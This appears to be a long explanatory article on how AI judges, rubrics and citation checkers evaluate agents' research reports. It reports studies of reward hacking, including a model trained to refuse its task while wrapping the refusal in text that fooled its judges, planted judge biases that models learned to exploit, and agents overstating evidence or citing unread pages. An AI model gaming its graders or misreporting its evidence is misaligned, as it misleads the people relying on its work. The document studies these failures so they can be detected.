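The best judges' scores are almost the same as the human reference scores of 94.5 and 90.5, but this comparison slightly overstates how well they do on coding traces. The 90.5 averages the scores of two groups, hired annotators (94.8) and the researchers' own group (86.2). The best judge was about five points behind the hired annotators, though people had an advantage because their own labels helped settle the final answers. Only 145 of the coding criteria were unmet, so small differences between models mean little.

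The judges erred mostly by accepting partial evidence or by adding requirements to the rubric. For example, one criterion required all information in a report to date from 2019–2023, and the judge passed a report that stated this time frame but used older evidence further down. In another case, a judge failed an answer that described a safeguard because the answer didn't explicitly call it necessary. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding traces and too lenient on research reports, so a judge's record on one type of work is a poor guide to its record on another.

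All these scores cover criteria that are easier to judge. Before testing any judge, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preference, bundled several conditions or depended on missing information, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to measure it against. They removed only about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, but the rubrics they started from were already written to be checkable. "The recommendation follows from the evidence" is probably the most important criterion for the market-entry report, and it would have been unlikely to get into the benchmark.

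### Several criteria at once, or several votes

Judging one criterion per call is expensive, so evaluators often put several in the same call. On research reports, Peng and colleagues found that batching two to four criteria changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding traces, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with just two criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five. The figures are rough because these tests used a fifth of the benchmark, but every model lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call.

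Gandalf didn't have this problem. Its F1 was 0.870 with four criteria per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.858 with 64, while the cost fell from $71.85 to $9.87. Its F1 probably stayed steady because an agent can go back to the files for each criterion, whereas a single call has to judge every criterion in one pass over a very long text.

Another common technique is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each vote is right with probability p, and the votes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability:

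p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each of three independent votes has a probability p = 0.8 of being correct, the majority is correct with probability 0.896, so voting reduces random errors. If a systematic error lowers p to 0.4, the majority is correct with probability 0.352, so voting makes the mistake more likely.

Peng and colleagues found that taking five votes from the same judge added at most 1.1 points on research reports and up to 4.3 on coding traces, and that further votes added little. GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points on coding traces with nine votes. On about a fifth of the coding criteria, it usually gave the wrong answer, so repeating the question couldn't help. Votes from different models may help more if the models don't make the same errors.

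### Judges that have to find the fault themselves

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether AI judges give research agents' work a lower score when it contains a fault. They used a language model to plant one fault in each of the agents' traces and reports, such as a fabricated finding, a citation that doesn't support its claim or an important omission. Two people checked every altered version. The judge scored the original and the altered version separately on general qualities, and it succeeded only if the original got the higher score.

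The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of the faults in reasoning, 54.5% of those in tool use and 47.5% of those in final reports. These results are better than they look, because a judge that gives the sound and faulty versions the same mark is counted as failing, so guessing would score below 50%. Many of the failures may be ties of this kind. Still, a tie doesn't help a client detect the fault.

AI judges scored 94.7 on one benchmark of research reports and 47.5 on another. The benchmarks use different measures, but the judges were also asked different questions. Peng and colleagues asked whether a report met a specific requirement, while Wang and colleagues asked for marks on broad qualities and checked whether a small fault lowered them. Farrow and colleagues likewise found that judges detected more planted medical errors with criteria written for the particular question than with general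 criteria.

When the judges scored single passages instead of whole reports, their success rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 32.5% to 56.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to see in the whole report, so a careful evaluator would score both the passages and the whole report. But even these success rates come from comparing a faulty version with its original, and the battery company has no clean copy of its report to compare against.

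Dividing up the grading doesn't always make it more accurate. In a RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of having a model score an answer. They used four sets of material that experts had graded: school essays, biology answers, attempts by agents to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method, a single model call with the experts' rubric, usually came closest to the experts' scores. Scores usually got worse when a model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria or rewrote the instructions.

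One exception is grading biology answers against long lists of required items. Marking each item in a separate call cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error from 26% of the scale to 16%, but it didn't help the stronger GPT-4.1. Experts had also written these lists, which is quite different from asking a model to come up with the parts of an overall impression.

The study's headline reduction in error, 9 to 25 percentage points, mainly reflects the choice of model, because the baselines used the same plain method with weaker models. The comparison with human graders is more useful. On the essays, GPT-4.1 was 3 points closer to the experts than non-expert graders were. On the biology answers, its advantage was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between graders. GPT-4.1 also cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. Each task had only three human graders.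 The AI judges are now old, and newer ones might well do better.

### Length, order and family

AI judges' verdicts can also depend on things unrelated to quality, such as the order in which a judge reads two answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four open-weight models compare pairs of answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the order changed. These models were small or old, and stronger ones may be more consistent. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a reversal as a tie. A judge that marks one deliverable against a rubric avoids the problem because it has no second answer to compare.

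Length is harder to separate from quality, since a longer report may deserve its higher score. Awuni and colleagues measured a different bias, judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. The difference remained after they controlled for length and estimated quality. Judges also found their own family's text easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of the preference.

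AI judges still favor their own answers when they are given a rubric. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines AI judges of medical answers, judges moved their own answers up by 1.22 places with a five-criterion rubric and 1.26 without one. Those five criteria were general and left a lot of room for taste, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found the same problem with criteria that a program can check. They asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. When the code failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own code as code from unrelated models. Most other judges had much smaller biases, and a few had none. Some of this bias may not be preference, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it again when judging.

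The bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench's medical conversations. A company can reduce it by choosing a judge from a different model family than its agent's, or by taking a majority vote of judges from several families, though Pombal and colleagues found that voting didn't remove it entirely. They also found more bias on criteria that deduct points than on those that award them. So the battery company's adviser might do better to give 10 points for mentioning the legal bar to entry than to deduct 10 for omitting it.

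## What happens when agents are trained on rubric scores

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. An AI judge scores a model's answers against a rubric, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. This can improve the model, but over many attempts it can also reinforce answers that the judge overrates, so the score may be a less reliable measure of quality after training than before.

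### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a known answer or a test. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to open-ended questions by taking the reward from a rubric.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical questions. Another language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. At each step, the model being trained writes 16 answers to a question without seeing the rubric, and a judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores them. An algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

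advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the answers' advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The program adjusts the model to make text like the fourth answer more likely and text like the first less likely. It then moves on to other questions.

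Training on rubric scores became popular after a comparison with training on ratings from a judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Models trained on rubric scores did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench. In a separate experiment that used some of HealthBench's questions for training, the model scored 23.9% after training on plain ratings and 35.9% after training on rubric scores.

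GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement on HealthBench may come from the model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. That can't explain the 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, so the model evidently did learn something useful.

### Why a good test can be a bad target

Reward hacking is when a model learns to raise its score without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. It can happen even with a fairly accurate judge.

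If a judge's errors are random, they mostly slow training down. The judge in the earlier example, which wrongly passed 10% of unmet criteria, shrank real differences between reports by 15%. Better reports still scored higher on average, so training with that judge would push the model toward writing better reports.

But suppose the false passes happen mostly when a report opens with a confident summary. A few of the 16 drafts will have one by chance, and they will score higher. Training then leads the model to open more reports this way, until nearly all of them do and the false-pass rate is far above 10%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

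*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. It cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which reversing the reward on 40% of maths questions lowered one model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although another model collapsed with 30% reversed. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

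Errors that nobody planted can have a similar effect. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, using judges that saw the solution but not the right answer. The weakest judge accepted 78% of one model's test answers before training and 99% after, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 43%. With a stronger judge, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy stayed at 61%. One solution that the stronger judge wrongly accepted was correct until the last line, where it gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Training the same model on the true answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so it had room to improve.

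### When the judge is wrong

Maths problems have known answers, so Wang could count the wrong answers that the judges accepted. For open-ended questions, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers but did not influence the training.

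The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions, each time once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

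exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Questions | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
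| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger models had the same problem. The medical rate under the weak judge rose by about 25 percentage points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The panel's scores are better evidence of harm than the exploitation rate. A noisy judge will newly credit some criteria by accident, so part of the initial 39% rate probably has nothing to do with learning. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out, even if the number of false credits stays the same. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

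The panel can also be wrong, since all three judges could make the same mistake. But its unanimous rejections matched the verdicts of medical and science experts about as well as human graders match each other, and requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the rate a cautious estimate.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. The three main kinds were about equally common, and would look like this in the market-entry report:

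- **Accepting part of a requirement (36%).** The criterion asks for the name of the safety certificate and the time it takes to obtain. The report gives only the name, and the judge passes it.
- **Treating something implied as stated (35%).** The criterion requires the report to say that the company can't legally enter next year. The report says that approval "can be a lengthy process", and the judge fills in the rest.
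- **Matching too loosely (29%).** The criterion asks for the import duty on home batteries. The report gives the duty on consumer electronics, and the judge accepts it because the topic is close enough.

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, and each kind made up nearly the same share of the total. A better judge therefore reduces the problem a lot, but doesn't seem to eliminate any kind of mistake.

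### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a perfect judge would miss faults that the rubric leaves out. To see how much this matters in training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong judge. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without them.

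The judges working without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% concerned the absence of errors or other faults. A longer answer has more chances to include what a rubric rewards, and the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They also contained more incorrect claims. The researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance, so the link between the rubrics' balance and these changes is only a correlation.

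When judging without rubrics, the judges had instructions to look especially hard for false claims and to mark down padding, so human readers might have rated the long answers higher. The drop was also much smaller on HealthBench's questions, at 0.24 points overall.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with another model and other judges. Training raised the model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that prompt, including one that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

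That work attributes the problem to adding up the weights of separate criteria. When the researchers deleted the key advice from the untrained model's answers, the reward fell by only 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they reworded an answer. Naming one more item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. In the market-entry report, listing another competitor could likewise raise the reward more than working out whether entry is legal.

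Shortening the answers didn't help. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them, with the wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. The full remedy, which also voids a group's credit for specified failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage also depends on the subject, since judges without rubrics overwhelmingly preferred the trained model in creative and other writing.

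### Planting a bias to watch the model find it

An ordinary judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell when reward hacking began or what caused it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a training setup with a known bias. One judge scores each answer normally, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a chosen irrelevant feature. The four features tested were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a particular format.

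The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on two sets of questions, for eight runs in total. Six ended in reward hacking, which began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias.

The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. Blessing phrases were about as common in good health answers as in poor ones, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the ordinary part of the reward discouraged it at first, and the model began exploiting it only after step 450. Six runs are not many, but if this pattern holds more widely, the first biases to cause trouble are those that look most like quality, such as a preference for thoroughness.

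Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs and estimates when hacking began, without being told about the bias. The better version found the hacking in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three. The agent only detects hacking, so someone still has to repair the reward. The planted bonus was also large, so natural biases may take longer to appear and be harder to spot.

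### Judges that reason before scoring

A natural remedy is a judge that reasons before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this by treating one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, used those judges to train other models, and had the large model score the results.

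Models trained by judges that gave a score immediately eventually got nearly perfect marks from the training judge and falling marks from the large model. This hacking happened at every judge size tested, though later with larger judges. Giving a judge rubrics written by the large model made its scores more accurate before training but didn't prevent the hacking.

With reasoning judges, the large judge's marks also kept rising. But one model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse the task and surround its refusal with text that misled the judge into approving it. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them used this strategy. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different questions. The model scored 89.6% in the benchmark's creative writing category, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting the large judge's instructions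 to warn against the trick didn't help.

This is a shared error, meaning that two checkers make the same mistake and their agreement hides it. The outcome isn't inevitable, since models trained from two other starting points did much worse on Arena-Hard. But a second AI judge, even one from another company, gives less protection than it appears to. A person who read a few of these answers would have noticed the problem immediately.

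### Changing the rubric at every step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30–50% of its criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stayed fair. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing on many steps, while a generally better answer nearly always benefits.

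When a medical model was trained on all of the rubric criteria, its score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score for the same answers kept climbing to 72%. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% for the medical model, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

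These gains are limited. The stronger judge's score still fell after its peak, by 16 points instead of 22 on the science questions. The stronger judge also still rejected about 37% of the medical criteria and 30% of the science criteria that the training judge had passed. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave worse results than dropping none.

The best scores during training were nearly the same with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped the ordinary medical run at step 240 would have done at least as well. But developers can't tell when to stop from the training judge's score. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

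Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping them together. But dropout can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing the rubric before training.

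### What this means for someone reading a score

A high rubric score is weaker evidence of quality if the model's developer trained it on similar rubrics. Suppose that half of a model's reports are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones score above 0.8. A report that scores above 0.8 then has an 80% chance of being good. If training raises those shares to 95% of good reports and 60% of bad ones, the chance falls to 61%. Even if training also improves the model so that 60% of its reports are good, the chance is still only 70%.

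It is uncertain how far these results apply to today's agents. The experiments in this section used models much smaller than the leading ones and had them answer questions, not produce spreadsheets and slide decks. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of training on long agent tasks, and 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model.

A customer usually can't find out which rubrics a developer used, but can choose criteria that training is less likely to have covered. An agent can satisfy "clearly organised" or "discusses risks" by habit in almost any report. A criterion about the safety certificate in one particular country is much harder to satisfy that way, though a lenient judge may still wrongly mark it as met. The customer should also give substantial weight to faults, such as false claims and padding, and have someone read a few high-scoring reports without the rubric.

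An agent's score also depends on whether it has seen the criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed their untrained medical model the rubric, its average score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75, higher than any amount of training achieved. Giving the agent the adviser's list is therefore a good way to get a report that covers it, but the company then needs other criteria, which the agent hasn't seen, to check the quality of the rest of the report. The same applies if the company asks for twenty drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, since that also favours drafts that the judge overrates.

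## Checking each claim against its source

Most of the market-entry report's 120 claims could get through rubric grading without anybody looking them up. In claim-by-claim checking, a person or program compares each factual claim in the report with the source meant to support it. This catches wrong numbers and overstated findings that no rubric criterion mentions, but it works much better for single facts than for conclusions.

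### One sentence, step by step

The method grew out of FActScore (2023), which broke a model's answer into short statements and scored each against a knowledge source, and successors such as SAFE and VeriScore, which searched the web for the evidence. Suppose the agent wrote this sentence, with a link at the end to a trade association's article:

> Home batteries face an import duty of only 4%, and sales doubled last year because the government raised its subsidy, making this the fastest-growing market in the region.

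The checker first splits the sentence into four claims that could be true or false separately: the duty, the doubling of sales, its cause and the regional ranking. Each claim has to keep its context, since "sales doubled" means little without the product, the country and the year.

Next, the checker decides which claims need evidence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a language model for this step, with instructions to require a citation for concrete facts, numbers, comparisons and attributions, but not for transitions, restatements of the question or summaries of claims already cited. All four battery claims need evidence.

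Then the checker looks for the source. A link at the end of a sentence may cover the whole sentence or only the last clause, and writers rarely make clear which. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. In the battery example, the article is the obvious candidate for every claim, but the report also cites the official tariff schedule two paragraphs earlier. A source that doesn't exist is a different fault from a real source that doesn't support the claim, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out.

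The checker now reads the sources and judges each claim:

| Claim | What the sources contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The duty is 4% | Nothing in the article, but the tariff schedule lists 4% | Fully supported |
| Sales doubled last year | A rise from 11,000 to 19,000 systems | Partly supported |
| The subsidy caused the rise | The subsidy and sales went up in the same year | Partly supported |
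| The market is the fastest-growing in the region | No figures for other countries | Not supported |

Finally, the checker combines the verdicts. The usual measure is citation recall:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources support / claims that need a source

The sentence scores 25% if only full support counts and 50% if partial support earns half a point. Under the strict rule, it scores 0% if the checker never looks at the tariff schedule. Some checkers judge whole sentences and would fail this one. Citation scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

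Partial support is the hardest verdict to get right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, list five ways in which a claim can overstate a source that is on the right topic. It can turn an association into a cause, a possibility into a certainty, a finding about one group into a general one, an old figure into a current one, or a range into an exact number. They took 198 claims that a cited passage justified, paired each with a slightly stronger version that the passage didn't justify, and asked four language models how well the passage supported each version. In 47% of the comparisons, the model scored the stronger version at least as high as the justified one. Asking whether the evidence was strong enough for the wording cut this to 24.5%, so anyone setting up an AI checker should include that question.

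### Claims that carry no citation

If a checker looks only at cited claims, an agent can score well by leaving citations off doubtful ones. Such a checker also skips checkable claims, because writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, therefore checks uncited claims too. It sorts claims into six types and verifies three: claims with their own citation, uncited claims that rely on a source cited in the same paragraph, and uncited claims that rely on a source cited in an earlier paragraph. The other three types are structural, internal to the report or otherwise impossible to check against a source.

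To find a missing source, a language model identifies the earlier sentences that a claim depends on, and the claim inherits their citations:

candidate sources = the sentence's own citations + the citations of the earlier sentences it depends on

In the battery example, this would link the 4% duty to the tariff schedule. A wrong link may cause a false alarm but should rarely cause a false pass, since the checker still has to find support for the claim in the source.

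Each step adds errors. In the inexpensive setup that Han and colleagues chose, the program extracted about 91% of the claims that human annotators identified, so it never checked roughly one in eleven. Its F1 score was 0.79 for separating checkable claims from the rest and 0.87 for deciding whether claims were supported.

DEER looks for evidence in the sources the report cites, not on the open web. If the agent wrote that no competitor plans to enter the country and cited nothing relevant anywhere in the report, DEER would class the claim as having no source and leave it unverified. The agent may still have had a source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that pages the agent had retrieved but not cited supported 14–53% of claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A checker with access to the agent's search record could compare the claim with those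 pages.

### How often citations hold up

The links in agents' reports nearly always work, but the pages they open support the claims much less often. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents and checked whether each link opened, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the specific facts. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of claims passed the fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 77%, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. A claim that failed may still be true, because the judge also failed claims when the page didn't contain the facts or when the judge was uncertain.

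More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models mix up facts from different pages as the pages accumulate. The size of the drop is uncertain because they tested only two models this way and an agent that makes two calls probably cites very little, but the share fell at nearly every step for both models.

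In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured citation recall in three of the top-ranked open-source research systems and found 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent scored low partly because its reports sometimes cite the system's internal notes instead of the web pages behind them. Only about 11% of its errors were statements that its own material didn't support. For TrajectoryKit, that share was 95%, and a typical error was an invented, precise statistic attached to a real source. These figures are approximate because they rely on automatic verdicts, which matched human ones for 76% of the sentences in a small test.

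Some of this seems easy to improve. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q not to use information without a citation, its recall on a larger set of questions rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, though chance could explain a gain of that size. Agents can also make checking easier by quoting their sources. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine word-for-word quotation to 97.9% of its clinical claims. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the source. The reviewer still has to judge whether it supports the claim, but can read a sentence instead of a whole page.

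### Supported is not the same as true

A claim can match its source and still be false, as when an agent takes a 4% duty from a tariff schedule that predates an increase. A claim can also be true without a citation. In *DREAM* (2026), the research system Smolagents scored below 5 for citation integrity because it hardly ever linked claims to sources, but it scored 58 for factuality, the highest of three open-source systems.

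Finding several sources for a claim doesn't help if they all copied the same one. For example, three websites might put a country's battery market at $400 million, all taking the number from a blogger's guess. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 constructed cases like this, giving them the pages, including the weak original. The claims were fictional, so the models couldn't know them from training. Seven models presented the claim as established fact in 29–96% of cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%. These five also accepted 79–100% of similar claims that had independent evidence, so general caution doesn't explain their low rates. Because the cases were constructed, they can't show how common the problem is on the real web.

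An agent can also judge a source correctly but fail to pass that judgement to the next step. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it judged 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly. But when they passed only its written summary to the next step, 76 of the 100 final answers called the claim established. That number fell to 3 when they also passed on its verdict. A company that has one agent gather evidence and another write the report should therefore have the first agent label weak sources.

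A checker can also investigate the source itself. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), which is about misleading documents, instructs a model to search for outside confirmation of a document's main figures and to check whether the institution named in it publishes that kind of work.

### An answer key that experts got wrong

To measure how well a checker separates true claims from false ones, researchers need to know which claims are true. They usually ask experts to label the claims once and then treat the labels as fixed. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on research reports and found that the experts made too many mistakes for it to work.

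PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory wrote questions about subjects they had published on, and AI research systems wrote reports in answer. Each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, then judged a sample of about 40 important or risky claims from each.

The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among these. They made 120 by taking a real sentence from a report and planting an error, such as a misattributed source, a reversed cause or a missing qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims that they had confirmed against a cited source. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

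The specialists, working alone, judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because most of them were wrong. The specialists must have caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors, depending on how many of the sound claims they judged correctly.

The task was hard even for specialists. The evidence was often spread over several technical papers, and a difficult claim could take hours to settle. Adding a second expert may not help much. In a pilot, second reviewers from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which increased agreement without making the labels more accurate.

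Huang and colleagues therefore let the key change. In their audit-then-score procedure, every entry in the key has a verdict and the reasons for it. A new checking agent, the challenger, judges the same claims and has to submit its own verdict and evidence wherever it disagrees with the key. An auditor, in this case the specialist, compares the two arguments and changes the key if the challenger's is stronger. The researchers then score the challenger against the revised key.

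For example, the battery company's adviser might have marked the 4% duty as correct. If a challenger then produced a recent amendment that raised the duty, the auditor would correct the entry. If the key were fixed, the challenger would lose a point for a correct challenge.

The specialists went through three rounds of audits, with a stronger challenger each time:

| Round | Challenger | Accuracy on the hidden claims | Claims that needed expert work |
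|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

In the first audit, the specialists initially misjudged 40 hidden claims that the challenger judged correctly, and they accepted its verdict on 32 of them. On another 23 hidden claims, the specialists were right and the challenger was wrong, and they kept their own verdict on 19. This suggests that they weighed the arguments rather than just deferring to the challenger, although a second look at the disputed claims may have helped by itself.

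Another 16 claims stayed wrong because the specialists and the agent had made the same mistake. When the challenger agrees with the key, there is no dispute to audit, so a shared error stays in the key until a later challenger notices it. After the last round, the key was still wrong on 13 of the 143 hidden claims.

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' checking agent, searches the wider literature instead of relying on the report's citations. It summarises the documents it finds and then asks follow-up questions about details. With GPT-4.1, it matched the final key on 83.4% of claims, compared with at most 58.5% for older methods that judge from search snippets. The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval somewhat, because its own challenges had helped to revise the key. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a key can gradually come to reflect its challengers' habits, and they plan to have experts audit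 it again after enough changes.

### When every claim has support

A report can mislead even if each of its claims has a source, because the agent chooses which evidence to present and how firmly to state the result. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the term "smoothing" for turning mixed or limited evidence into a conclusion more decisive than the sources justify. The paper's checker extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches them for evidence that contradicts or limits it. A judge weighs both sets and scores the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5.

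A score of 3 or more counts as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 25–27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, since a human annotator who checked a sample of the judge's flags agreed with only 62% of them.

This is partly because agents often don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and relied mostly on search snippets for the rest, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their wording to the evidence, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. However, checking claims against their sources covers only the documents that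 a report cites. If the agent found a survey showing that few households can afford a battery and left it out, the check would miss the omission.

Well-supported claims may still not justify the recommendation, so someone also has to assess the reasoning. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) maps how two reports on the same question get from evidence to conclusions. A judge then compares them and requests outside checks only for claims that could affect its verdict. The results matched human preferences for 69 of 80 pairs of reports. But both reports in a pair can make bad recommendations, even when people prefer the one that is better argued.

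Citation recall also doesn't measure omissions such as the safety certificate, and deleting poorly supported claims would raise the score. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures omissions by following Wikipedia links to list relationships between topics that a report is expected to cover, then checking how many it does cover. The best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, had an overall coverage score of 57%. A good report could leave out many of these relationships, so not every omission is a fault. The lists also won't include the certificate if Wikipedia doesn't cover it.

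## Spot checks and what a sample can show

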